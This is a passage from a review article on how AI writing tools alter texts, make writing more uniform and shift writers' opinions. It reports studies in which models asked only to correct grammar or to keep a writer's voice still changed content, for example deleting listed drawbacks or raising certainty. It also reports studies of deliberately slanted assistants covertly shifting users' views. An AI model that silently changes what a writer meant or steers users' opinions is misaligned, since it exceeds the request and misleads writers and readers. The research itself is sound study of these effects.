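The same researchers also had three models revise 86 essays about self-driving cars that people had written in 2021. The writers had revised their own drafts after feedback from experts, so the researchers could compare the models' revisions with human ones. To measure changes in meaning, they converted each draft into a set of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar content. Human revisions shifted the essays' meaning a little, in various directions. The models' revisions shifted it further and in a common direction, towards support for self-driving cars. In one example, a model deleted the drawbacks that the writer had listed.

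Some of this happened even when the models were asked only to correct grammar. On one version of the measure, those requests moved the essays by 0.010 to 0.013, and by about three times as much when the models also received the experts' feedback. That feedback recommends changes to the content, so it conflicted with the request to correct only grammar. Despite its name, the "minimal" condition told the model to rewrite the essay at a similar length. On a second version of the measure, two of the models moved essays by 0.24 to 0.35 under that instruction and by only 0.04 to 0.05 when asked to correct grammar. Some of the published examples show that a grammar request can still change a claim, but it is far safer than a request to rewrite.

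Chen and Chen (2026) found a similar pattern in short messages in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*. They had four small open models polish messages that people had rated for hostility, politeness and other qualities, then tested whether a program trained on human writing could still tell which senders were the most hostile. For every 10% of the words a model changed, the program lost about 10% of its ability to rank messages by hostility, but under 1% of its ability to detect irony or topic. One model turned "some drunk moron will start another one soon" into a calm prediction of another incident. When asked to fix only grammar, the models changed just 3% to 6% of the words.

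Readers might learn to allow for polishing, but they cannot recover what it has removed. When Chen and Chen retrained their program on messages polished by the model that had removed the most hostility, the program recovered only 39% of the loss. Human readers with more context might do better.

Asking a model to keep the writer's voice helps somewhat. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), such instructions reduced the changes to the style of personal stories by about a third, but the style still shifted in the same direction. Chen and Chen found that a request to preserve tone had no effect on one model's edits, while another model preserved it by changing almost nothing.

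### More opinionated or more neutral?

British writers seemed more extreme with AI, while American essays more often took no side. One likely reason is that every British writer had stated a position before the chatbot wrote anything, and the chatbot received it as a rating, as reasons or as a paragraph. The Americans started with a question and a chat window, so they could ask for an essay without saying what they thought. A model that isn't given a position may well present both sides.

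The amount of text the model wrote cannot by itself explain the difference. AI increased perceived extremity most in the British paragraphs that a chatbot wrote from bullet points, which should have been the most moderate if more AI text meant more neutrality.

The two studies also measured different things. British readers judged how extreme the writer seemed, whereas in the American study GPT-4o sorted essays into for, against and neutral. If a writer firmly argues that money brings happiness only up to a point, the essay could count as neutral and still sound confident. Readers who can't tell what the writer of a muddled paragraph thinks may also place that writer near the middle of the scale, so a clearer version of the same view would look more extreme. The topics differed too, and "it depends" is a more natural answer to a question about happiness than to a proposed law.

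Other experiments confirm that the direction of the change depends on the subject and the request. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine models to draft or improve social media posts while preserving their voice and meaning. The models still tended to move posts towards one side of a topic, such as towards gun control and against atheism. When one model improved posts about feminism, its changes mostly favoured feminism. With a bias like that, the same model can make supporters sound more opinionated and opponents more neutral.

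Models also change how certain a claim sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models reword sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the expressed certainty as to lower it. One turned a possible explanation for a finding on a chest X-ray into a definite one. The overall increase in certainty fits the British result, in which writers seemed more confident.

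A different request can reverse the effect. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. Asked to make a paragraph hold up under peer review, GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the original claims and retracted another 8%. Asked only to polish, it added no more unsupported qualifications than the originals contained. Two doctoral students checked the retractions against the full papers and judged most of them justified corrections, but found most of the added qualifications redundant. Some of the changes therefore made the text more accurate but moved it further from what its writers had said.

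These results suggest that the British and American findings are compatible. A direct test would give people the same question and chatbot, and randomly assign some of them to tell it their opinion first.

### AI-written peer reviews

People may take more care when a text is part of their professional work. The researchers who ran the American experiment examined this using peer reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. The detector Pangram classed 21% of about 75,000 reviews as AI-generated. They then compared about 18,000 reviews of 9,000 papers, with one human review and one AI-written review for each paper.

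Human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity, while AI-written reviews were 136% more likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the work. AI-written reviews also came with slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 compared with 4.13. The researchers describe this 0.3-point gap as a full point in their own summary.

According to ICLR (2025), reviewers could use an LLM if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the output. It is therefore wrong to describe AI use at ICLR as forbidden and to argue from this that reviewers who risked their reputations would have made sure the text matched their views. No one knows what these reviewers privately thought of the papers. Those who left the writing to a model may also have been busier or less expert, and might have focused on different points even without it.

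The scores suggest that many reviewers who submitted AI-written reviews made their own judgement, choosing the score and leaving the text to a model. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had AI systems review 60 of the conference's papers with no human involved. A GPT system's scores averaged 7.3 and a Claude system's 6.1, while human reviewers' scores averaged 4.3. The scores that people submitted with AI-written reviews were much closer to the human average than to either AI average.

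Scores from AI-written reviews still agreed less with the conference's decisions than scores from human reviews did. In pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average score 82% of the time with human reviews and 71% of the time with AI-written reviews. The gap may exist partly because a typical paper had more human reviews than AI-written ones, and averaging more scores reduces noise.

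*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, in which lighter use of LLMs had almost no effect on scores or acceptance rates. Some reviewers could not use LLMs, while others could use them to understand papers and polish their own text. Average scores were 3.31 under the ban and 3.32 without it, and acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%. Reviews were 5.5% to 7% longer when LLMs were allowed.

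Many reviewers broke the rules, which could have hidden an effect. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of those banned from using an LLM said they had used one, as did 91.5% of those allowed to. But that gap of 69 percentage points is large enough that a sizeable effect of permitted use on scores should have shown up. Neither group was allowed to let a model write or judge the review, so we can't tell from this trial what happens when reviewers do that.

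### Is "distortion" the right word?

Röttger and colleagues use "distortion" for any systematic difference between how readers see writers through AI-assisted text and how they see them through their own, so even making a paragraph clearer can count as distortion. They also treat the unaided paragraph as the true picture of the writer, though in about a third of cases the writers themselves disagreed. People can hold a firm, well-informed view and still write a hesitant paragraph about it.

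Writers' approval of a text doesn't prove that it says what they meant, either. They may have mistaken fluent prose for an accurate account of their views, or the AI's arguments may have changed what they thought. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), AI suggestions lowered people's sense that a text was their own by about 1 point on a seven-point scale, and matching the suggestions to their style restored less than half of that. The heavy users in the American experiment were satisfied with their essays even though they felt the essays were not in their voice.

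Nothing depended on the British paragraphs, so the writers had little reason to check them closely. People with more at stake may be more careful. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) looked at how clinicians corrected medical notes drafted by an AI. In the passages they replaced, they removed 6,990 expressions of uncertainty and added 10,381. They were evidently willing to change how certain a note sounded, though we can't tell from these edits how many errors they missed.

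Röttger and colleagues provide the best evidence that AI distorts what writers mean. They compared readers' impressions with the writers' own answers to the same questions, rather than treating the unaided paragraph as the truth. AI made those impressions less accurate. If it had only clarified clumsy writing, they should have become more accurate.

It is fair to call the effect of AI "distortion" when the text leads readers to misjudge a writer's confidence, education or strength of opinion. The word fits poorly when AI makes the text clearer, since most writers want that and it need not mislead anyone.

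## Does everyone's writing become more alike?

After a chatbot rewrote the British writers' paragraphs, readers saw less difference between the writers. The texts can also become more alike, which researchers call homogenisation. Researchers can only detect this by comparing many people's texts, because even an excellent story may share its plot with many others.

### How researchers measure similarity

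Researchers usually start by turning each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The simplest way is to count words. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each write a sea story, and a program counts how often they use "storm" and "treasure". Ana's vector is (3, 4), Ben's is (4, 3) and Cleo's is (5, 0). If we draw the vectors as arrows on a graph, similar texts point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

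cosine = (product of the first numbers + product of the second numbers) ÷ (length of one arrow × length of the other)

All three arrows have a length of 5, so the cosines are:

- Ana and Ben: (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ 25 = 0.96
- Ana and Cleo: (3 × 5 + 4 × 0) ÷ 25 = 0.60
- Ben and Cleo: (4 × 5 + 3 × 0) ÷ 25 = 0.80

The average is 0.79. If Cleo takes a plot from a chatbot and the counts for that story become (4, 3), the cosines are 0.96, 0.96 and 1.00, and the average rises to 0.97.

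Some researchers instead compare each text with the average of the others. Ana's story has an average cosine of 0.78 with Ben's and Cleo's original stories, but a cosine of 0.82 with the average of their vectors, (4.5, 1.5). Scores from the two methods are therefore not comparable.

Word counts measure similarity of wording. "The captain hid the gold" and "The skipper concealed the treasure" describe the same event but share only the word "the". To compare ideas, researchers use a language model to convert each text into an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Embeddings also reflect tone and phrasing, so a higher cosine similarity between them does not prove that the ideas have converged.

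Researchers need a different method to measure similarity in style. They can score each text on features such as variety of vocabulary, then calculate the variance of the scores, which measures how widely they spread. Scores of 4, 5 and 6 have the same average as 2, 5 and 8, but only a ninth of the variance.

### Better stories that resemble one another

The best-known experiment on this question is in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024). In it, 293 people in Britain each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. About a third wrote alone. Another third could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. Of those with access to GPT-4, 88% requested at least one idea. They could read the ideas but not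 copy and paste them.

Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing that some writers had AI help. Access to five AI ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1% and usefulness ratings by 9.0%. Usefulness covered how well a story suited its audience and how likely it was to be published. With one idea, the gains were 5.4% and 3.7%. Writers who had scored low on an earlier creativity test gained most, while the most creative gained little.

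The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser measured the cosine similarity between each story and the average of the others in its group, multiplied by 100. Access to one idea raised this score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Among the 95 stories by people who wrote alone, the scores spanned 8.1 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, that range implies an SD of about 1.6, so the increases are roughly half an SD. They are 11% and 9% of the range, but the range is a poor basis for judging their size because it depends only on the two most extreme stories.

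Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which people who each do what is best for themselves leave the group worse off. A writer gets better ratings by using AI ideas, but if every writer uses them, readers have a narrower range of stories to choose from. Doshi and Hauser warn of a downward spiral in which good ratings encourage more AI use, which makes stories still more alike.

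Their experiment supports both halves of the dilemma but does not test the spiral. Each rater read only six stories, two on each topic, so they had little chance to tire of a repeated plot. Readers who saw many such stories might stop finding them novel, and writers would then have less reason to use AI. For the spiral to occur, writers would also have to notice that AI helps them. Writers with access to AI ideas did not rate their own stories any higher than writers without access rated theirs, so they would have to learn this from reviews or sales.

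### The pull towards Western writing

AI suggestions can also make groups of writers resemble each other. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) reports an experiment with 60 people who had always lived in India and 58 who had always lived in the United States. Each wrote four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and the fourth was an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some participants saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed.

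AI suggestions raised the average cosine similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic from 0.48 to 0.54, an increase of 0.44 SD. Agarwal and colleagues measured each group's shift by comparing texts written with suggestions in one country to texts written without them in the other. Suggestions brought Indian texts 0.22 SD closer to unaided American ones, and American texts 0.12 SD closer to unaided Indian ones.

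They also trained a program to tell Indian writers from American ones. It was right 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the emails, which contain few cultural references, its accuracy dropped from 83% to 60%, little better than the 55% it would have achieved by always guessing "Indian".

The model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a favourite food and Christmas for a festival. Three Indian participants with suggestions chose sushi, and none without them did. But Indian participants chose Christmas about as often with suggestions (5 of 36) as without (3 of 24). The descriptions changed more noticeably than the choices. One participant without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, while one with suggestions wrote about family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth".

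The evidence that the groups converged is stronger than the evidence about which group moved further. Indian participants took 53% of their text from suggestions and Americans took 42%, so the Indian participants may have moved further partly because they used the tool more. The results are also less certain than the statistical tests imply, because the tests treat nearly 7,000 pairs of texts as independent observations. Those pairs come from only 118 people, and each text appears in dozens of pairs.

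### Style before and after ChatGPT

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) analysed more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets. Its best-known finding is from an experiment in which the variance of writing complexity fell by 21% to 50% when models rewrote texts. This does not show that real-world writing lost that much variety.

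Sourati and colleagues studied 318,490 stories from a Reddit forum, 379,583 local news articles from the site Patch and 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers. They scored the texts on five features, such as the proportion of different words and the distance between grammatically linked words, and calculated the variance in each month's scores. After ChatGPT's release, variance began to fall or fell faster in all three collections. In the abstracts, it was already falling and then fell nearly three times as fast.

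They also tested whether the share of AI-written text, as estimated by a detector, predicted later changes in variance. It did for Reddit and the abstracts but not for Patch, the only collection where variance dropped suddenly at ChatGPT's release. Few contributors could have been using ChatGPT by then. The Reddit result relies on a model that looks back 20 months, in data that end only 24 months after the release. ChatGPT didn't exist for most of the months studied, so nearly everything the detector flagged in those months must have been a false alarm. The timing fits an effect of LLMs, but these data cannot rule out other causes.

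The rewriting experiment gives clearer evidence of cause. Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT's release and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite them. Their main results cover two instructions, to rephrase the text or to improve its syntax and grammar. Variance fell by between 16% and 51% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, instruction and type of text. It rose by 23% in the other, where Llama 3 improved the syntax and grammar of the abstracts.

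In this experiment a model rewrote every text and nobody edited the result, whereas real writers use such tools selectively. For that reason, *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) treats a similar rewriting test as an upper bound on the effect of LLMs. It examines whether a program can identify an author's native language from a research paper written in English. Rewriting by an LLM weakened the clues more than the passage of time had. In published papers, most of the weakening came before LLMs, and the further drop afterwards was not statistically significant.

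### Can a program still tell who wrote it?

Sourati and colleagues also tested whether a program could infer a writer's traits after an LLM had rewritten the text. They used texts by people whose age, gender, political party, personality or values they knew from records or questionnaires. Programs trained on the original texts did worse on the rewritten versions for every trait, by 5 to 9 points on a 100-point measure of accuracy. The score for predicting the age group of members of the US Congress fell from 35 to 26, close to the 24 expected by chance. The score for gender fell from 69 to 62, still well above the 50 expected by chance. The programs mostly erred by classing too many writers as older, male or Democratic.

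Some of this loss may have occurred because the programs had not been trained on text in the models' style. Chen and Chen recovered part of a similar loss by retraining their program on polished messages. The claims about individual clues are weaker. Nature Asia's press release about the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists the link between pronoun use and extraversion among those that LLMs weakened, but the correlation fell only from 0.064 to 0.055, a trivial change that took it below the threshold for statistical significance.

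Sourati and colleagues conclude that the models preserved the texts' core meaning, because 87% of the cosines between original and rewritten versions were above 0.95. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two quite different texts can have a high cosine if they share a topic. Doshi and Hauser, who also used OpenAI's embeddings, found that people who wrote alone scored an average of 83 out of 100 for similarity to AI ideas they had never seen. A rewrite can therefore change an important claim without lowering the score much.

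### The same words in 34 languages

Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, looked for the words that LLMs favour in news articles. Juzek gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences in each language and compared its continuations with the original endings. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 continuations but only 16 original endings. Verbs with a similar meaning were among the words the model favoured most in 24 of the 34 languages.

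Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, the use of each language's top 20 AI-favoured words rose in 26 languages and fell in 8. The average change was a 15.1% increase, while the use of comparison words fell by 4.5%. Use of the AI-favoured words rose by 71% in German and 26% in English, but fell by 33% in Persian and 30% in Japanese. With 50 words per language instead of 20, the average increase was 9.9%.

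The finding held up when Juzek varied the prompts, the amount of text and the comparison words. But it is a correlation, and the mix of news sources in the collection changed from year to year. Juzek could not adjust for this because the sentences were not labelled by source. These changes may explain the large falls in Persian and Japanese, and could also explain some of the increases.

The study is good evidence that words LLMs favour became more common in the news in most languages, but it provides little evidence on whether the news became more uniform. The method picks out words that people rarely use. The ten highest-ranked English words appeared only 18 times in total across 100,000 original sentence endings, so even a large percentage increase barely changes a typical page. Juzek also notes that the languages are not necessarily becoming more similar overall, and cites a study of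 English news in which LLM-style vocabulary increased but the evidence of homogenisation was unclear.

### How large is the effect on average?

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 61 results from 19 studies that compared people who used generative AI with people who did not. Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports that work made with AI was more alike by an average of 0.334 SD. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, the average piece of work made with AI is more like other people's than about 63% of unaided work is. De Rooij and Biskjaer call the effect small and find that publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results, does not explain it.

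AI increased similarity most when people proposed ideas for a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and less in open-ended exercises, such as listing creative uses for a paperclip. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that De Rooij and Biskjaer found no strong evidence of differences between these open-ended exercises, writing and visual art. Only a few studies compared real essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common, but those comparisons also showed a small loss of diversity.

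An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), estimated a much larger effect, with AI use reducing the diversity of ideas by 0.86 SD. The two estimates may differ because the reviews covered different mixes of tasks, and idea generation produces the most convergence. The smaller estimate is probably the better guide for writing, because it comes from a newer review that included writing tasks.

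### Evidence against convergence

People's wording can become more alike without their ideas doing so. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied computer code, where the two are easier to separate. Between 2019 and mid-2026, the text of entries to Kaggle programming contests became more alike. For example, more programmers started their random-number generators from 42, a habit that comes from a joke in a Douglas Adams novel and that LLMs seem to have reinforced. But Burtch found no evidence that the programmers' approaches to the problems had become more alike.

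*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* found that phrases shared between conference papers were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, and that the papers' vocabulary grew wider. An experiment with student essays found no convergence. Together with the weaker effects in open-ended tasks, these results suggest that AI does not make all writing more alike.

### Where does the sameness come from?

One possible cause is that many people use the same model, but the evidence suggests that choosing different ones may not help much. Dolan describes a study in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people. Individual chatbots did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but the chatbots' answers resembled one another much more than the people's did. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites research in which writing converged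 even when people used models from different companies.

Models differ more in the words they favour. In Juzek's study, the English rankings of AI-favoured words correlated at 0.85 between GPT and Claude Haiku, but at only 0.46 between GPT and Gemini. Using several models might therefore make wording more varied but add little variety of ideas.

Writing becomes more alike partly because of how companies train their models. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which people wrote argumentative essays alone, with a basic language model, or with a version further trained on human feedback. Only the version trained on feedback made the essays more alike. Sourati and colleagues suggest that such training steers a model towards the preferences of a limited group of raters.

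Shared prompts may also make writing more alike, but the main experiments cannot separate their effect from the model's. In Doshi and Hauser's study, GPT-4 received the same one-sentence request whenever a writer with the sea topic asked for an idea, and writers could not reword it.

Even so, more varied prompts may not be enough. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* also describes an analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays, in which each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. Changing the prompts and settings did not remove the difference. GPT-4 wrote its essays without a human co-writer, who might have added some variety.

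Doshi and Hauser's writers had to compose every sentence themselves and their stories still converged, so light editing of AI text cannot be the whole cause. The writers seem to have anchored on the AI ideas they read. People who submit a chatbot's text almost unchanged, as many of Noy and Zhang's professionals did, probably end up with even more similar texts. Few experiments have tested this directly, and *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that researchers have rarely varied the stage at which people contribute.

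Offering writers more suggestions from the same prompt does not clearly make their work less alike. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, similarity rose slightly less with five ideas than with one, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Suggestions designed to differ may work better. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) proposes drawing them from AI personas with different characters. It also recounts an experiment in which summaries written with an LLM were more alike than unaided ones and kept more of the source's keywords (40% compared with 31%). Some of that sameness was probably useful, since accurate summaries of one text ought to resemble each other.

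There is less evidence on whether newer models reduce the effect. The English words that GPT models favour changed little between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1-mini; Juzek's rankings for the two models had a correlation of 0.92. Some conspicuous words may become less common once people recognise them as signs of AI, but Juzek cites research in which other words that LLMs favour kept spreading. Burtch's data, which run to mid-2026, include code written when much newer models were available, and its wording had still become more alike. The experiments on stories and essays used GPT-4o or earlier models, so they cannot show whether current models offer writers a wider range of ideas.

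## Does the tool change what the writer thinks?

Writers who read a model's ideas tend to build on them, even when they write every sentence themselves. If the subject is a public issue, this could change the writer's opinion as well as the text. To test this, researchers have people write with an assistant that favours one side, then survey their views.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large test. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to reply, in at least five sentences, to a Reddit-style post asking whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3, which suggested how to continue whenever they paused. They could accept a suggestion word by word, ask for another or keep typing. Without telling participants, the researchers had instructed the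 assistant to explain why social media is good for society in one group and why it is bad in the other.

A separate group of 500 judges then rated the opinion in each sentence. People who wrote alone were slightly critical of social media, with 38% of their sentences arguing that it is bad and 28% that it is good. People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue the assistant's side. The average opinion in the posts moved by about 0.5 standard deviations.

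The writers' own attitudes moved less than half as far. In a survey after the task, 45% of the people whose assistant had favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone, a shift of 0.22 SD. The critical assistant moved attitudes by 0.19 SD the other way. Since the two assistants had opposite effects, the cause must be their slant and not the experience of writing with help.

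Haste explains only part of the change in the posts. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and took 11.5% entirely from the assistant. Posts by people who finished in under 160 seconds shifted most, but posts by people who took four to six minutes still shifted by 0.34 SD.

Few participants noticed the slant. Among those who seemed to share the assistant's view, 10% disagreed that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who seemed to oppose it. These groups are approximate because Jakesch and colleagues asked participants for their prior opinions only after the task, in case asking beforehand made people feel bound to defend them. The recalled opinions leaned towards the assistant's side by 0.14 SD, perhaps because some people remembered their old view as closer to their new one.

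### More topics, and a measure of earlier opinions

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including most of the same team, published two more experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

In the first study, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone, and another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third read a list of the model's arguments, then wrote without the assistant. The assistant moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with writing alone, and it had a stronger effect than the list.

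That comparison makes it unlikely that the arguments alone caused the whole shift, but it does not prove that writing made the difference. Participants may have paid more attention to the suggestions than they would to a list, which people can skim. The suggestions appeared one at a time, where the writer was already looking, and continued the writer's own sentence.

Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of assistant users who accepted none of the suggested words. They chose to refuse the suggestions, so they may have differed from other users to begin with. But in the earlier experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, the people who accepted nothing would have started out less favourable to testing, which would make any shift towards it look smaller.

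To fill the gap left by Jakesch and colleagues, the researchers in the second experiment recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. They then assigned each person to write about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 gave suggestions that leaned left or right, depending on the topic. Participants who had the assistant moved from their earlier positions towards the view its suggestions favoured, while those without it did not.

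The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift. Disclaimers also failed to change how British writers edited AI paragraphs in Röttger and colleagues' study. A general warning may be hard to act on because writers cannot easily tell which of their thoughts began with a suggestion. About three-quarters of the people given the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Williams-Ceci suggests that a warning might work better if it appeared beside each biased suggestion.

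### From finding ideas to judging them

How could a suggestion that someone rejects still affect their opinion? In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a slanted AI assistant. The researchers replayed each session on screen, pausing it to ask what the writer had been thinking.

People normally start by searching their memory for experiences and arguments. In these sessions, a suggestion often arrived before the writers had finished searching, and they stopped to read it. One said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." The writers asked themselves whether they agreed with the words on the screen instead of what they thought.

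Many writers accepted a suggestion because it was well phrased or did not contradict them, even if they would not have raised the point themselves. One had planned to stress the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Writers then adapted the accepted text, often by adding examples from their own lives. Some who rejected a suggestion wrote a counterargument, so the assistant still influenced what they wrote about. Writers felt in control throughout because they could always delete or change the text.

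Bhat and colleagues call this "reactive writing". They looked for signs of it in 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds. If the same program had run for the people writing alone, its suggestions would have been on screen for an estimated 72 seconds. People with the assistant probably spent the extra 40 seconds or so reading and judging the suggestions.

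Writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as bullying or loneliness, had about four times the odds of covering it. The odds were still 1.65 times as high when counting only the words they typed themselves. These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because the assistant continued whatever the person had started, so someone already writing about bullying would get suggestions about bullying.

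Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. The critical assistant led people to write more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and the favourable one led them to write more about global connections. But Bhat and colleagues did not test whether the people who changed topics were also the ones who changed their minds.

### Believing what one has written

Long before LLMs, psychologists found that people's opinions can change when they write in favour of a position. They have proposed several reasons:

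- Cognitive dissonance theory holds that people feel discomfort when their words contradict their beliefs, and reduce it by changing the beliefs.
- According to self-perception theory, people without a firm view work out what they think partly from what they have said or done.
- In biased scanning, writing for one side brings that side's arguments to mind, and they are still easy to recall when someone asks for an opinion.

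A large test supports the basic effect but not the dissonance explanation. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* reports results from 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. Some wrote an essay against their own view, and others wrote a neutral one. The first group were students arguing for higher tuition fees, according to the researchers in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*.

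Dissonance theory predicts that attitudes will change more among students who felt free to refuse, because those who wrote under instruction can blame the instruction. The replication found no significant difference between the two groups. Yet attitudes did differ between students who had argued for higher fees and those who had written a neutral essay. Self-perception theory also has difficulty explaining this result, since an essay written to order is weak evidence of what its author believes. Biased scanning fits the result better, because writers think of supporting arguments whether or not they had a choice.

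Biased scanning also fits well with reactive writing. The assistant supplies ideas from one side, and the writer finds reasons and examples to support them. By the time writers take the survey, they have spent several minutes working on one side of the debate. Bhat and colleagues point to research on self-persuasion, in which people are persuaded more by arguments they develop themselves than by someone else's. This could explain why the assistant had more effect than the list.

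Jakesch and colleagues doubted that the model's arguments had simply persuaded participants, because its influence appeared in their first sentences and stayed about the same throughout. This is weak evidence, since the first suggestions could change the first sentences without changing anyone's mind. The researchers also considered whether participants had deferred to the assistant as an expert. Most participants called it knowledgeable, even when its suggestions opposed their views, but their comments gave little sign that they felt obliged to follow it.

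To test directly whether reactive writing causes the shift, researchers could have some writers list their own ideas before the suggestions begin. If it does, those writers' opinions should move less than the others'. Mor Naaman, who worked on all three studies, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts.

### Accepting a revision

Writers who finish a message before the model changes it have already worked out what they want to say. Saumure and Meyer tested this at the Wharton School in *Do We Write What AI Tells Us To?* Participants wrote an opinionated message, then saw a GPT-4 revision that was more positive or more negative.

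The revisions substantially influenced what people chose to communicate. Participants accepted positive revisions more readily than negative ones, and those who started with a negative opinion resisted the model less. Saumure and Meyer call this persuasion, but they describe changes in messages, not in attitudes. Someone who accepts a kinder version of a complaint may be just as annoyed and only want to sound polite. The result does suggest that writing a complete message first gives the text only limited protection from the model's influence.

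### Slanted assistants and ordinary ones

All the evidence of changed attitudes comes from assistants that researchers deliberately slanted. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong slant to find out what such a tool could do. In a sample of the full sentences their assistant suggested, 86% supported the intended side. Ordinary assistants may lean one way on some topics, as Tsirtsis and colleagues found with social media posts, but their suggestions do not usually support one side of a question in nearly every sentence.

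An experiment on gender stereotypes suggests that an assistant's slant matters more than its presence. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) asked 123 students to write a career plan for a fictional graduate. The graduates' biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns. The researchers then measured the share of sentences in the plans that portrayed the graduate as independent, ambitious or successful.

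Students who wrote alone used such sentences more for men than for women, by 12 percentage points. The gap was 24 points with an assistant instructed to follow gender stereotypes and 3 points with a "neutral" assistant instructed to avoid them. Neither was an ordinary assistant. Each gap rests on only about 20 essays about men and 20 about women, and the students' own attitudes may not have changed.

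Slanted suggestions influence writers less when they go against an entrenched habit. In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2026) had 414 people write short stories, some of them with single-word suggestions like those on a phone keyboard. Suggestions that went against stereotypes, such as "she" for a president, sometimes led to more anti-stereotypical stories. But writers overrode these suggestions more often than ones that matched the stereotype, and stereotypical stories remained more common in every scenario. Single words may also influence writers less than whole sentences do.

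Jakesch and colleagues asked whether social media is good for society, a topic on which they expected few people to have fixed views. Among those who wrote alone, 35% thought it was, 33% thought it was not, and the rest were undecided. The later experiments show that the effect is not limited to such topics, since they included the death penalty, on which many people have firm opinions. Even so, the overall shift across their four topics could combine a large change on fracking with a small one on the death penalty.

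### Does the shift last?

Participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. To reduce this risk, Jakesch and colleagues did not ask the main question straight after the writing task, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues mixed theirs with questions on unrelated topics. When Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what the study was about, only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. The failed warnings also count against this explanation, because people who knew the suggestions were biased had a reason to correct for them, but their views shifted just as much.

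The desire to be consistent is harder to rule out. Someone who has just written that standardised tests are fair may hesitate to say the opposite a few minutes later. Their answer could also reflect the arguments freshest in their mind rather than a lasting change of view.

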